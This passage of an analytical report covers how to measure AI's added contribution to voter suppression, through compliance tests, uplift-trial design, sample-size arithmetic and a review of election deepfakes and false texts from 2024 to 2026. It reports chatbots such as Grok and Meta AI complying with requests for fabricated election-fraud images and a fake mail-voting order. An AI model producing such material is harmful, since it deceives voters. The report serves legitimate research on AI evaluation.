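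The sample contains only one scheme that used AI, and investigators identified its senders. Taken alone, it gives an attribution rate of 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Ten schemes with AI and ten without would be little better. If investigators identified the senders of six of the ten schemes without AI and three of the ten with it, a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time even if AI had no effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attribution rate from 60 to 30 per cent, an assessor would need about 42 schemes of each kind.

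Recent schemes have also had less time to reach an outcome. Mackey's case took almost nine years from his first tweet to the reversal. It would have counted as a conviction the day after the jury's verdict, but now counts as no liability. Comparisons should use the same period for every scheme, such as the first two years, and treat unsolved cases as still open. Leaving unsolved cases out of the average time to attribution would make investigators look faster than they are.

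With so few cases, an assessor should publish the raw counts, such as "1 of 1", and describe each case separately. The assessor should also test any estimate of AI's effect on attribution using attribution rates above and below the rate without AI, since senders can be easier to trace when they use hosted models and harder when they use local ones.

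## Testing models and running uplift trials

Court cases are too rare to show what AI adds to voter suppression, but researchers can gather evidence faster by running experiments. In a compliance test, they send a model harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. In an uplift trial, they give some people AI for a task and others only ordinary tools, then compare the results. Compliance tests are much cheaper, but only an uplift trial includes the group without AI that researchers need to measure marginal uplift.

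### The Brennan Center's tests of 2026

The Brennan Center ran compliance tests between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of the seven authors, described them to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. All six disputed every claim, even after repeated questioning.

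The chatbots were less reliable on details. A third of their responses had factual errors, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, so about a sixth had both. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down.

The researchers then asked for fabricated evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused to write a batch of 100 prompts for image generators and similar tools, but xAI's Grok wrote them. Every tool tested then produced some convincing fakes. According to Ahmed, these included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

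Norden said each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. That could describe a tool that fulfilled 20 requests out of 100 or one that fulfilled 95, so an assessor needs the number of requests and refusals for each tool to compare them.

In October the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two companies' tools had become easier to misuse and the others had changed little.

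| Tool | Change between the first tests and October |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Drew cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had occasionally produced |
| Gemini | Made more realistic images, without a visible watermark but still with an invisible one |
| Meta AI | Made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, with some garbled text |
| Other generators | Little change |

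Ahmed also reports that in the first tests, ChatGPT's faster version had less strict safeguards than its slower one, but that OpenAI had closed this gap by October.

One company improved, two got worse and the others stayed about the same, so these results are weak evidence of a general decline. Some changes could also be due to chance, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. A model that refuses a particular request half the time has a one-in-four chance of refusing in April and complying in October, even if its safeguards haven't changed. Researchers can guard against this by sending each request many times and reporting the share refused.

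Most of the fakes were also about fraud rather than how to vote. A picture of ballot stuffing may damage trust in an election, but it isn't a deceptive election practice unless someone uses it to keep people from voting. The fake order on mail voting is closer to one, because it could convince people that they can't vote by post. So even a full set of refusal rates from these tests would be a poor guide to how models handle requests for false polling notices.

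Other tests are more relevant to how voters might discover that a message is false. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for the digital labels that California now requires on AI-generated images. According to Norden, Gemini was an exception, and its answers improved as a result. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed whether six leading models give accurate, up-to-date answers about voter eligibility and election procedures, which a voter would need when asking a chatbot to check a false polling date before the polls close.

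Older compliance tests are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested image tools, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, with a list of 40 requests and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. Comparing this figure with the 2026 results wouldn't reveal a trend, because the requests and tools were different.

### Why a willing model may add no harm

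Suppose a model fulfils 95 of 100 requests for false polling notices. Someone with a word processor could probably write all 100 and photocopy the best one thousands of times. The model might save a few minutes per notice, which hardly matters if printing and delivery take days. Some senders, like Douglass Mackey, download material that other people made.

A low compliance rate can also be misleading, because a sender needs only one usable recording for a robocall. If six tools each have an independent 10 per cent chance of fulfilling a request, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If a seventh tool never refuses, the safeguards on the other six make little difference. An assessor should look at the least restrictive tool a sender could realistically use, including models that people can download and run themselves.

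The number of requests a company refuses doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. Many of those users may have wanted the images as a joke, and others could have turned to a different tool.

Compliance tests are most informative when every model fails, because AI can't yet add to harm by producing a kind of material that no available model can produce. When a model succeeds, researchers can make the test more useful by asking someone with the sender's skills to produce the same item without AI. They would record the time and cost of both versions and ask independent raters to compare them. AI may have added something if its version was clearly better, cheaper or quicker to make.

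### Designing an uplift trial

A full trial extends this comparison to many people and randomly assigns them to AI or ordinary tools. It should represent a particular sender and scheme, such as a lone operative with a $1,500 budget who wants to produce a recorded call and a printed notice in two languages. The participants should resemble that sender, so campaign volunteers with no audio or design training would be better than computer science students.

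The election should be fictional, with an invented county and candidates, so that the materials would be useless in a real scheme. Participants should work on computers that can't send files elsewhere, and the researchers should delete everything they don't need for their analysis.

#### What the control group needs

People in the control group should have search engines, templates, image-editing software and mail merge, because a real sender would have them. If they had only a blank page and no internet, almost any AI model would look useful. Many ordinary programs now include generative AI, so researchers also need to decide in advance which features to switch off.

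Both groups should be able to spend the same budget on help. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman hired a voice actress, so a control group that couldn't hire anybody would be worse off than they were. The researchers could offer voice recording, translation and design at set prices, and have staff do the work. They should also record how often participants explain the purpose of the job to somebody else, because AI may reduce the need for accomplices.

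The right control group depends on the question. To estimate how much generative AI as a whole adds, the control group should work without it. To estimate how much a new model adds to those already available, the control group should have access to the older models. The difference between groups will usually be smaller in the second case, but that doesn't mean AI as a whole adds little.

#### What to measure

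Time and cost are easy to record. Independent raters can judge quality by how official a notice looks, how natural a recording sounds and how accurate a translation is. The trial should also measure whether people believe the messages. A separate group of consenting adults would each read or hear one message about the fictional election, along with the other information a voter would normally have. Researchers would then ask them when and where the election takes place, how sure they are, and whether they would check.

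Intention to vote is a useful outcome to measure for messages that discourage people, but a poor one for messages that give a false election date. Someone who believes the wrong date may be just as determined to vote as before, so a trial that measured only intentions could find no effect even if the message deceived everyone who saw it.

#### Blinding, preregistration and debriefing

The raters should not know which materials involved AI. Researchers can remove file names and present the two groups' work together in random order. At the end, they should ask raters to guess whether each item involved AI. If the guesses are much better than chance, the raters' opinions of AI may have influenced their scores.

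Before recruiting anyone, researchers should register the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. Otherwise, a team that measures time, cost, quality and belief in three languages could report whichever of the 12 results looks most striking. If AI had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

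Even though the election is fictional, readers need a clear debriefing before they leave, because they may remember a false rule and apply it to a real election. Prebunking, which warns people about false claims in advance, poses a similar problem. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* explains that a prebunking article has to describe a false claim clearly without making it persuasive enough to do harm.

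It's worth contacting readers again later to check whether the correction has lasted. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) offer a possible model in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, which tested articles and chatbot conversations in a two-wave study. The earlier *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) found that brief AI-written arguments against five election myths still had an effect after a week.

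### Lessons from biology trials

Biology offers useful methods because researchers there have already run controlled uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus.

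Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance, and an independent statistician assigned participants to groups. Two coordinators collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups' work before anyone assessed it. The participants knew whether they had AI, which is unavoidable in a trial like this.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

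#### When a task is too hard or too easy

The estimate is so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers learned more from partial progress. People with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

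A trial of deceptive messages would probably be too easy to show how much AI helps, because almost everyone can produce a false notice without it. If 95 per cent of the control group succeed, AI can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if it makes the notices far more convincing. Time, cost and quality would be better outcomes to measure than success or failure, and a small pilot would show whether the task is too easy.

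*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by contrast, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for statistical significance. Detailed observation is a good way to find out which steps AI makes easier. But estimating lost votes also requires measuring the size of AI's effect, and a description of ten people's work can't do that reliably. Researchers could observe participants closely in the pilot and then run a larger trial on the one or two outcomes that seem most likely to change.

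#### Controls who use AI anyway

Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the control group's devices and network, and barred participants from studying the tasks at home. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that control groups may also encounter AI through search results or get help from it indirectly by talking to other participants.

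If a share *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference shrinks to 1 − *c* of the true one. Detecting the smaller difference takes more people:

**required sample = sample for a clean trial ÷ (1 − *c*)²**

If a fifth of the control group uses AI, the trial needs 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times as many participants. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low, so keeping the control group from using AI is better. This would be easier in a supervised session of a few hours than in an eight-week trial.

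#### Novices and outdated models

Novices may not know how to get good results from AI. In the biology trial, people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues accept that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) assigned tasks to novices by background. Ten people without science training did the written and multiple-choice tasks, while 47 with science training and programming experience did the coding tasks. The results therefore can't show how much background mattered.

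An uplift trial for voter suppression should give the same tasks to both beginners and experienced campaign workers. A study of beginners can help predict whether newcomers will start schemes, but it may be a poor guide to how much an experienced operative like Steve Kramer gains from AI.

Models also change faster than researchers publish. Participants in the biology trial used models from summer 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Participants also got access to two new models released during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, which makes the result easier to interpret but means it goes out of date sooner.

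A short task reduces this problem. If each participant needs only an afternoon to make a notice and a recording, the researchers could repeat the trial whenever a much better model appears. They would need a new control group each time, because ordinary software and people's skills change as well.

### Why real turnout can't be the outcome

Researchers ultimately want to know whether AI-made messages keep more people from voting, but sending false voting information to real voters would itself be a deceptive election practice. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, because participants must not know which message is false if they are to be deceived, and they may then lose a vote that no debriefing can restore. Correcting the information before the polls close would protect them but remove the effect being measured. Lost votes can also change the result for people who never agreed to take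 part.

Mock elections are the closest safe substitute for real ones. Barton's 2009 experiment had 95 students in each group, too few to reliably detect a fall in turnout like the one he saw, from 11.6 to 6.3 per cent. That would take about 460 per group.

A larger version could compare an AI-made message with a human-made one. Participants would agree in advance that some messages about the mock election might be false, without knowing which. This would make them more suspicious than real voters, so the effects might differ in size in a real election, but the ratio between the two messages' effects could still be informative. The mock election should take place months away from any real one. Barton held his mock election on the same day as a real one, which made it more realistic but riskier.

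### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, using a 5 per cent significance level. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

**people per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group with the outcome, such as voting. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection.

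Kim and colleagues' comparison of Facebook users provides realistic turnout figures of 67.75 per cent without suppression ads and 65.89 per cent with them. Detecting that difference in an experiment would take about 10,000 people per group. If AI made the effect a quarter larger, turnout would fall to about 65.43 per cent, only 0.465 points lower than with human-made messages. Detecting this difference, a quarter of the original effect, would take about 16 times as many people, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference.

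| Question | Outcome in the two groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does a suppression message lower turnout? | 67.75% and 65.89% vote | 10,000 |
| Does AI make that effect a quarter larger? | 65.89% and 65.43% vote | 163,500 |
| Does AI double that effect? | 65.89% and 64.03% vote | 10,300 |
| Does AI make the effect in a mock election like Barton's a quarter larger? | 6.3% and 5.0% vote | 4,800 |
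| Does AI make a quarter more readers believe a false date? | 10% and 12.5% believe it | 2,500 |
| Does AI save a moderate amount of time? | Averages differ by half a standard deviation | 63 |

(The turnout rows show only the arithmetic. The belief figures are invented, and the last row uses the matching formula for averages, 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.5².)

The second row is another reason not to use real turnout. A trial with 163,500 people in each group would lower turnout by 1.86 points in one group and 2.325 points in the other, so the researchers would stop about 6,800 people from voting.

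Comparing two separate experiments, one with AI-made messages and one with human-made ones, would take even more people, because each experiment needs its own control group, which adds random error. Detecting the same difference, an effect a quarter larger for the AI-made messages, would require about 322,000 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1.3 million in total. An assessor can't expect the difference between two published studies of ordinary size to show what AI added.

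The belief trial also needs more than 2,500 readers per group if many of them see the same message. Readers of the same message tend to react alike because some messages are better than others. If *m* people read each message and their reactions have a correlation of *r*, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 50 readers per message and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 3.45, so each group would need about 8,600 readers and 170 different messages, each made by a different participant. A trial with one AI-made message and one human-made message would compare only those two messages, however many people read them.

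*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would increase every sample in the table by about 70 per cent. The stricter level is practical for a belief trial and sensible if the result will influence regulation.

Trials of a realistic size can show whether AI saves a sender time or money, improves the messages, and leads more people to believe them. For example, if belief in a false election date rose from 10 to 12.5 per cent, an assessor could raise the working estimate of the effect on turnout from 1 to 1.25 percentage points. This assumes that people who believe the AI-made message are as likely to learn the correct date in time to vote as people who believe a message made without AI.

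Trials can't show how many people will start schemes, whether a carrier will deliver the calls, or how fear of prosecution will affect a sender. An assessor needs evidence from real cases to answer these questions.

### What developers and the EU require

AI companies' election rules mostly concern what users may do. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits using its products for mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and bans political ads from its platform. It lets campaigns use its tools for everyday writing and translation. A lone sender could easily present a single false notice as everyday writing, so enforcement depends on whether OpenAI recognises the content.

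Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found similar prohibitions at Anthropic, which also tests its models on legitimate and illegitimate election requests. Anthropic runs these tests, including one of whether a model will run a campaign autonomously, before adding system prompts and monitoring. Because they test compliance, they can show what the model itself will do but not how much it adds to a sender's other options.

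Google's election statement covers deception in search, advertising and on YouTube, but Bernard notes that it doesn't discuss safeguards against using Gemini to make deceptive content. Meta's statement has no information about safeguards for its AI models, though its Llama usage policy prohibits disinformation. xAI had no clear election policy.

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they handle the most severe risks, also differ. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's framework had no manipulation threshold in its 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often, so an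 assessor should record the version in force when a model came out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for the risk of harmful manipulation, as well as for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to influence large populations or important decision-makers. It lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method but doesn't require them.

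Both the EU code and Google DeepMind's threshold are meant for very large-scale harm. A robocall that stops 700 people from voting could decide a close local race and still fall far below that scale. The code's safety chapter also applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, so it could exclude a small voice-cloning program even if a sender needs nothing more.

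## Checking against what happened in elections from 2024 to 2026

The elections since 2024 can test a forecast of uplift only if the forecast is precise enough to be wrong. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appeared a month before the US midterms of 3 November. No result could have contradicted its headline, because "could be" also allows for the threat turning out to be small.

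A testable forecast might be that at least five schemes in the midterms will each give false voting information to 10,000 or more people, and that their senders could not have done as well without AI. Before the vote, the assessor should write down the forecast, the records to be searched, and the date after which no new cases will be counted. Without that date, someone could always defend a forecast that failed in November by saying that another case might emerge next year.

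### Sorting incidents by purpose and by what AI contributed

Most lists of election deepfakes include any political content made with AI. Measuring voter suppression requires a much shorter list, limited to attempts to stop people from voting. It excludes AI-made attack ads, as well as rumours about rigged voting machines unless the sender was using them to keep people from voting.

For each incident that remains, the assessor should record what AI contributed, using one of four codes:

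- **Not used:** people made the message with ordinary tools.
- **Easy to replace:** the sender used AI but could have made something similar in time, with the same money and contacts, without it.
- **Hard to replace:** the sender could not have done so.
- **Unknown:** nobody has established how the sender made the message.

Whether AI wrote a text message will often have to be recorded as "unknown", because two sentences about a polling place don't show who or what wrote them. The table also needs a column for the sender's motive. The AI-generated voice in the 2024 New Hampshire robocall would have been fairly easy to replace, but Steve Kramer might never have made the calls if AI hadn't existed.

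### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

The best-known attempt at this kind of sorting is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether the maker of each meant to deceive, and for the deceptive ones they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

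Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive, and their most common purpose was campaigning. In California, for instance, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present the news so that the government couldn't punish them.

The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an image editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for at most a few hundred dollars each. One of the videos used a hired actor and no AI. Four of the 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 cases of political deception. The number of deceptive election practices must be lower still, because many political fakes are meant to win votes, such as Donald Trump's posts suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him.

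The price comparison is good evidence that senders could easily have produced a single item without AI, but it is weaker evidence about speed and volume. A $300 voice actor may be unavailable the night before an election, and a sender who wants 50 versions in 12 languages would pay much more than the estimate for one item suggests. Researchers also can't use the comparison to identify people who would not have attempted a scheme without AI.

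Fakes made without AI were far more common. The News Literacy Project, an educational non-profit, found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content, according to a count cited by Kapoor and Narayanan. Cheap fakes are made with ordinary editing, or by presenting real footage as something else. In India, an editor cut the word "not" out of a speech so that the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict his rival's victory. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. However, these ratios compare the number of items, and one deepfake may reach more people than several cheap fakes.

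Like Simon and Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false content mostly appeals to people who already agree with it. They add that people outside that group are very hard to fool. This should make voter suppression difficult, because its senders usually want the other side's supporters to stay at home. But senders can pose as someone those supporters trust, as they did in Maryland and New Hampshire, and AI has the best chance of adding to voter suppression by helping with such imitations.

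Other assessments of 2024 reached similar conclusions. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* observes that the New Hampshire robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the largest false stories of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's hurricane response. Another researcher, Schiff, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring hostility between parties, which is a real effect but different from keeping people away from the polls.

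Together, these reviews are strong evidence against forecasts of widespread AI-made deception in 2024, but they can't rule out a few small schemes that no journalist noticed.

### Fakes in which a candidate withdraws or calls for a boycott

Fakes in which a politician seems to withdraw from the race or ask supporters not to vote deserve separate treatment because they directly target participation. They misrepresent who is speaking, not the date or place of voting, and a supporter who believes one may see no reason to turn out.

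| Election | Fake | When it spread | Response | Result for the politician's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, January 2024 | Video of Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate for parliament, withdrawing | Election day | Speed unknown | She won her seat |
| Pakistan, February 2024 | Audio of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, calling for a boycott | Just before the vote | His party disowned it | Candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group |
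| Buenos Aires city, May 2025 | Video of Mauricio Macri, a former president, withdrawing his party's leading candidate | The night before | An electoral court ordered the platform X to remove it within hours | Third place, with about 16 per cent |
| Ireland, October 2025 | News bulletin in which Catherine Connolly, a presidential candidate, withdrew | A few days before | Connolly denounced it and Meta removed it | She won with 63 per cent |

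The number of distinct voters reached is unknown in all four cases. Views and shares are a poor substitute because they include people abroad, people who watched twice and people who shared a fake to warn their friends.

The Buenos Aires video probably doesn't meet the definition of a deceptive election practice. It appeared to show Macri asking his supporters to vote for a rival party's candidate, so someone who believed it would still have gone to the polls. Like the Maryland voting guide of 2006, it was an attempt to redirect votes. The Irish fake fits the definition much better. It imitated the national broadcaster, and its presenters appeared to confirm that the election would not go ahead, so anyone who believed it would have had no reason to go to the polls.

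We can't conclude from the three victories that the fakes failed. Suppose the Irish video reached 100,000 registered voters and lowered turnout among them by 3 percentage points, the top of the range for deceptive messages. That would be 3,000 lost votes, too few to change the result, since Connolly won by nearly half a million. Ireland had about 3.6 million registered voters, so national turnout would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point. Turnout was about 2 points higher than at the previous presidential election, and ordinary changes of that size would hide the effect of the fake. We also can't tell from the third place in Buenos Aires whether the fake there had an effect, because Macri's party might have finished third anyway.

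These results make a very large effect unlikely. If most of Connolly's supporters had believed she was out of the race, she could hardly have won so easily. But they had a few days to learn the truth, and she was on the news every day denying it. A little-known candidate whose fake withdrawal appears on election morning has much less chance of correcting it, as in Bangladesh. Changing the result in one constituency also requires deceiving far fewer people than changing a national result.

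AI was probably harder to replace here than in most of the 78 cases. Someone without AI could have forged a letter of withdrawal or hired a mimic for the audio of Khan, but faking a convincing bulletin with a candidate's face and several well-known presenters would have taken much more skill. Khan's party had used an authorised AI copy of his voice to campaign while he was in prison, so his supporters were used to hearing it and had more reason to take the fake audio seriously.

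The video may or may not have kept more people at home than a forged letter would have. A trial could compare the two using invented candidates, as with other false messages. These fakes are the best real examples so far of AI changing what a sender can make, but until someone runs such a trial, no one will have measured how many votes were lost as a result.

### The US midterms of November 2026

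By the 2026 midterms, AI was much better and campaigns used it far more, with the largest increase in advertising. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project said its figure was "almost certainly" too low because AI is difficult to detect.

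That is roughly a 2,700-fold rise in spending, but it is not evidence of voter suppression. The advertisements that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes attack candidates. For example, one showed a Republican embracing Hillary Clinton, and another showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans praising terrorism. None told anyone not to vote or pretended that a candidate had withdrawn. An assessor who counted all political AI content would nonetheless record the rise as a huge increase in harm.

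They may not have changed many votes either. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Republican strategists who think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most often deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory, like Connolly's, is weak evidence that they had no effect.

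False claims about the voting process need their own category. AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) describes posts alleging that touchscreen machines were switching votes from Democrats to Republicans. Officials blamed user error and badly adjusted screens, and said they had received no more complaints than in earlier years, although the subject got far more attention online. An assessor who counted posts would have concluded that the problem had grown sharply, even though complaints hadn't risen.

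Some of these claims were about suppression. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reports that after a ballot scanner broke down in Westchester County, New York, people spread baseless theories that Democrats or their allies were trying to suppress Republican votes. Nothing indicated that anyone had caused the fault on purpose. A search of news stories for "voter suppression" would pick up this episode, and the assessor would have to remove it by hand.

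#### The false texts in Georgia

The clearest example of false voting information came from Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. On election day, voters reported text messages telling them that their polling places had changed. *Here We Go Again* (Charles, 2026) reports that the county said it hadn't sent the messages and gave people a website and phone number for checking. The notice was public by about 3 p.m., roughly four hours before the polls closed. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, also issued a warning, saying that "a few voters" had reported such messages (95.5 WSB, *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters*, 2026).

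The coding table would list this case as "unknown" for the sender, the number of recipients and the use of AI. The intent is also unproven, because a campaign with an out-of-date list could have sent wrong addresses by mistake. If it was deliberate, it looks like a continuation of the baseline, because the sender could easily have done it without AI. A false change of polling place takes one sentence to write, and callers told the same lie in Canada in 2011.

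The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people received the texts. In the Canadian poll, only about one in 33 people who said they had received a misleading call had reported it. If "a few" complaints means five and the same rate applied in Georgia, about 165 people received the texts. If only one in 1,000 recipients complained, 5,000 people received them. The phone companies' records could establish the actual number, as they did in New Hampshire.

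#### Wrong answers from chatbots

AI can also give voters false information without anyone sending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene asked chatbots and Google's AI summaries when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible. Some models declined to answer. Among the answers he did get, accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 per cent, and it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

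A Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite found that 8 per cent of US adults, about 20 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5 to 8 per cent would mean that between 1 and 1.6 million people received a wrong answer. That is far more people than heard the Maryland, Wohl and Burkman, and New Hampshire calls combined.

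The real number of people misled is probably much smaller. Many users will have asked about candidates, and a wrong deadline for returning a postal ballot doesn't matter to someone who votes in person. An error can also help a voter, for example by giving a deadline that is too early. But accidental errors may well have misled more voters in 2026 than deliberate schemes did. The assessor should report these errors beside the estimate of uplift and never add them to it.

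#### What the early accounts found

Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, called election day mostly routine. PBS News (2026), which carried the AP story about the Westchester rumours, reported no verified examples of malfeasance in the hours before the polls closed.

These accounts give no evidence of AI-driven voter suppression on a large scale. But they are early, and they come from reporters rather than hotline logs or court files, where details of past schemes have usually emerged. Prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey more than four years after his tweets. A count that closed in the month of the election would have missed his case, so the midterm figures should stay provisional for at least two years.

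Turnout in 2026 can't provide the missing evidence. The federal government had tried to restrict postal voting and obtain states' voter rolls, and had threatened to prosecute some election officials. Ben Hovland, whom President Trump had dismissed from the federal Election Assistance Commission, told Fifield and Elkind that he feared the confusion would lead voters to "sit it out". Anyone who found unexpectedly low turnout in a county would have to separate the effect of false messages from the effect of these federal actions.

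### Who was in a position to notice

A scheme enters the record only if somebody sees the message, recognises that it is false and tells someone who keeps a list. Each step has become less reliable in some respects since 2024.

Private messages are the hardest to see, because outsiders learn of them only if a recipient passes them on. The Fulton County texts became known because recipients complained. A chatbot that seemed helpful would probably produce fewer complaints, because the people it fooled would not know anything was wrong.

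Establishing that a message involved AI is also difficult. Most chatbots can't recognise AI-generated images, as Ahmed reported, and a short text message offers even less evidence. Frances Haugen, who exposed internal documents from Facebook, told Xinhua that people change a post slightly each time until some versions get past moderation. If senders vary their messages in this way, an observer may record one campaign as several unrelated ones, or notice only the version that failed.

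Federal monitoring has shrunk as well. In early 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that investigated foreign influence, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped funding a network that local election offices used to share warnings. For domestic schemes, losing the network matters more than losing the task force. A clerk can still deal with a false text in one county but may not learn that voters in five other states received it too, so one large scheme can look like six less serious incidents.

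Other observers have replaced part of this. Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that AI companies ran their own election operations centres. The companies can see requests to their own models, as OpenAI's reports on foreign operations showed, but they choose what to publish. Thousands of lawyers also volunteered for the midterms, according to Law360's *Attys Ensure Voters' 'Right To Be Heard' In Midterm Elections*. Volunteers at polling stations are well placed to help voters who were sent to the wrong building, but they won't meet those who stayed at home because a message gave the wrong election date.

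Even the public fakes of 2024 are hard to count. WIRED's database had 78 entries, and the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, listed 133 deepfakes related to that year's elections. The method for estimating unseen schemes from two overlapping lists applies here. The estimated total would be 133 (78 × 133 ÷ 78) if all of WIRED's cases were also on the longer list, and 266 (78 × 133 ÷ 39) if only half were. To find the actual overlap, an assessor would have to remove the entries from late 2023, when the longer list began, and match the rest. Both lists depend on news coverage, so the true total is probably higher than the method suggests.

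### How to read an absence of incidents

A quiet record may mean that few people tried to suppress votes with AI, or that few people were in a position to notice. The chance of detection determines how much a quiet record can prove. Let *d* be the chance that a scheme gets into the record. If the assessor finds no AI-dependent schemes, and schemes happen independently of each other, then:

**largest plausible number of schemes = 3 ÷ *d***

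The 3 comes from the 95 per cent confidence level, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. If observers notice half of all schemes, a record of zero is compatible with up to 6 schemes. If they notice a tenth, the limit is 30, and if they notice one in 50, it is 150.

The same reasoning shows how much an election with no AI-dependent schemes on record should change an analyst's mind. Suppose one analyst expected one such scheme and another expected ten.

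| Chance of detection | Probability of an empty record if one scheme is expected | Probability if ten are expected | How strongly the empty record favours one over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | 90 to 1 |
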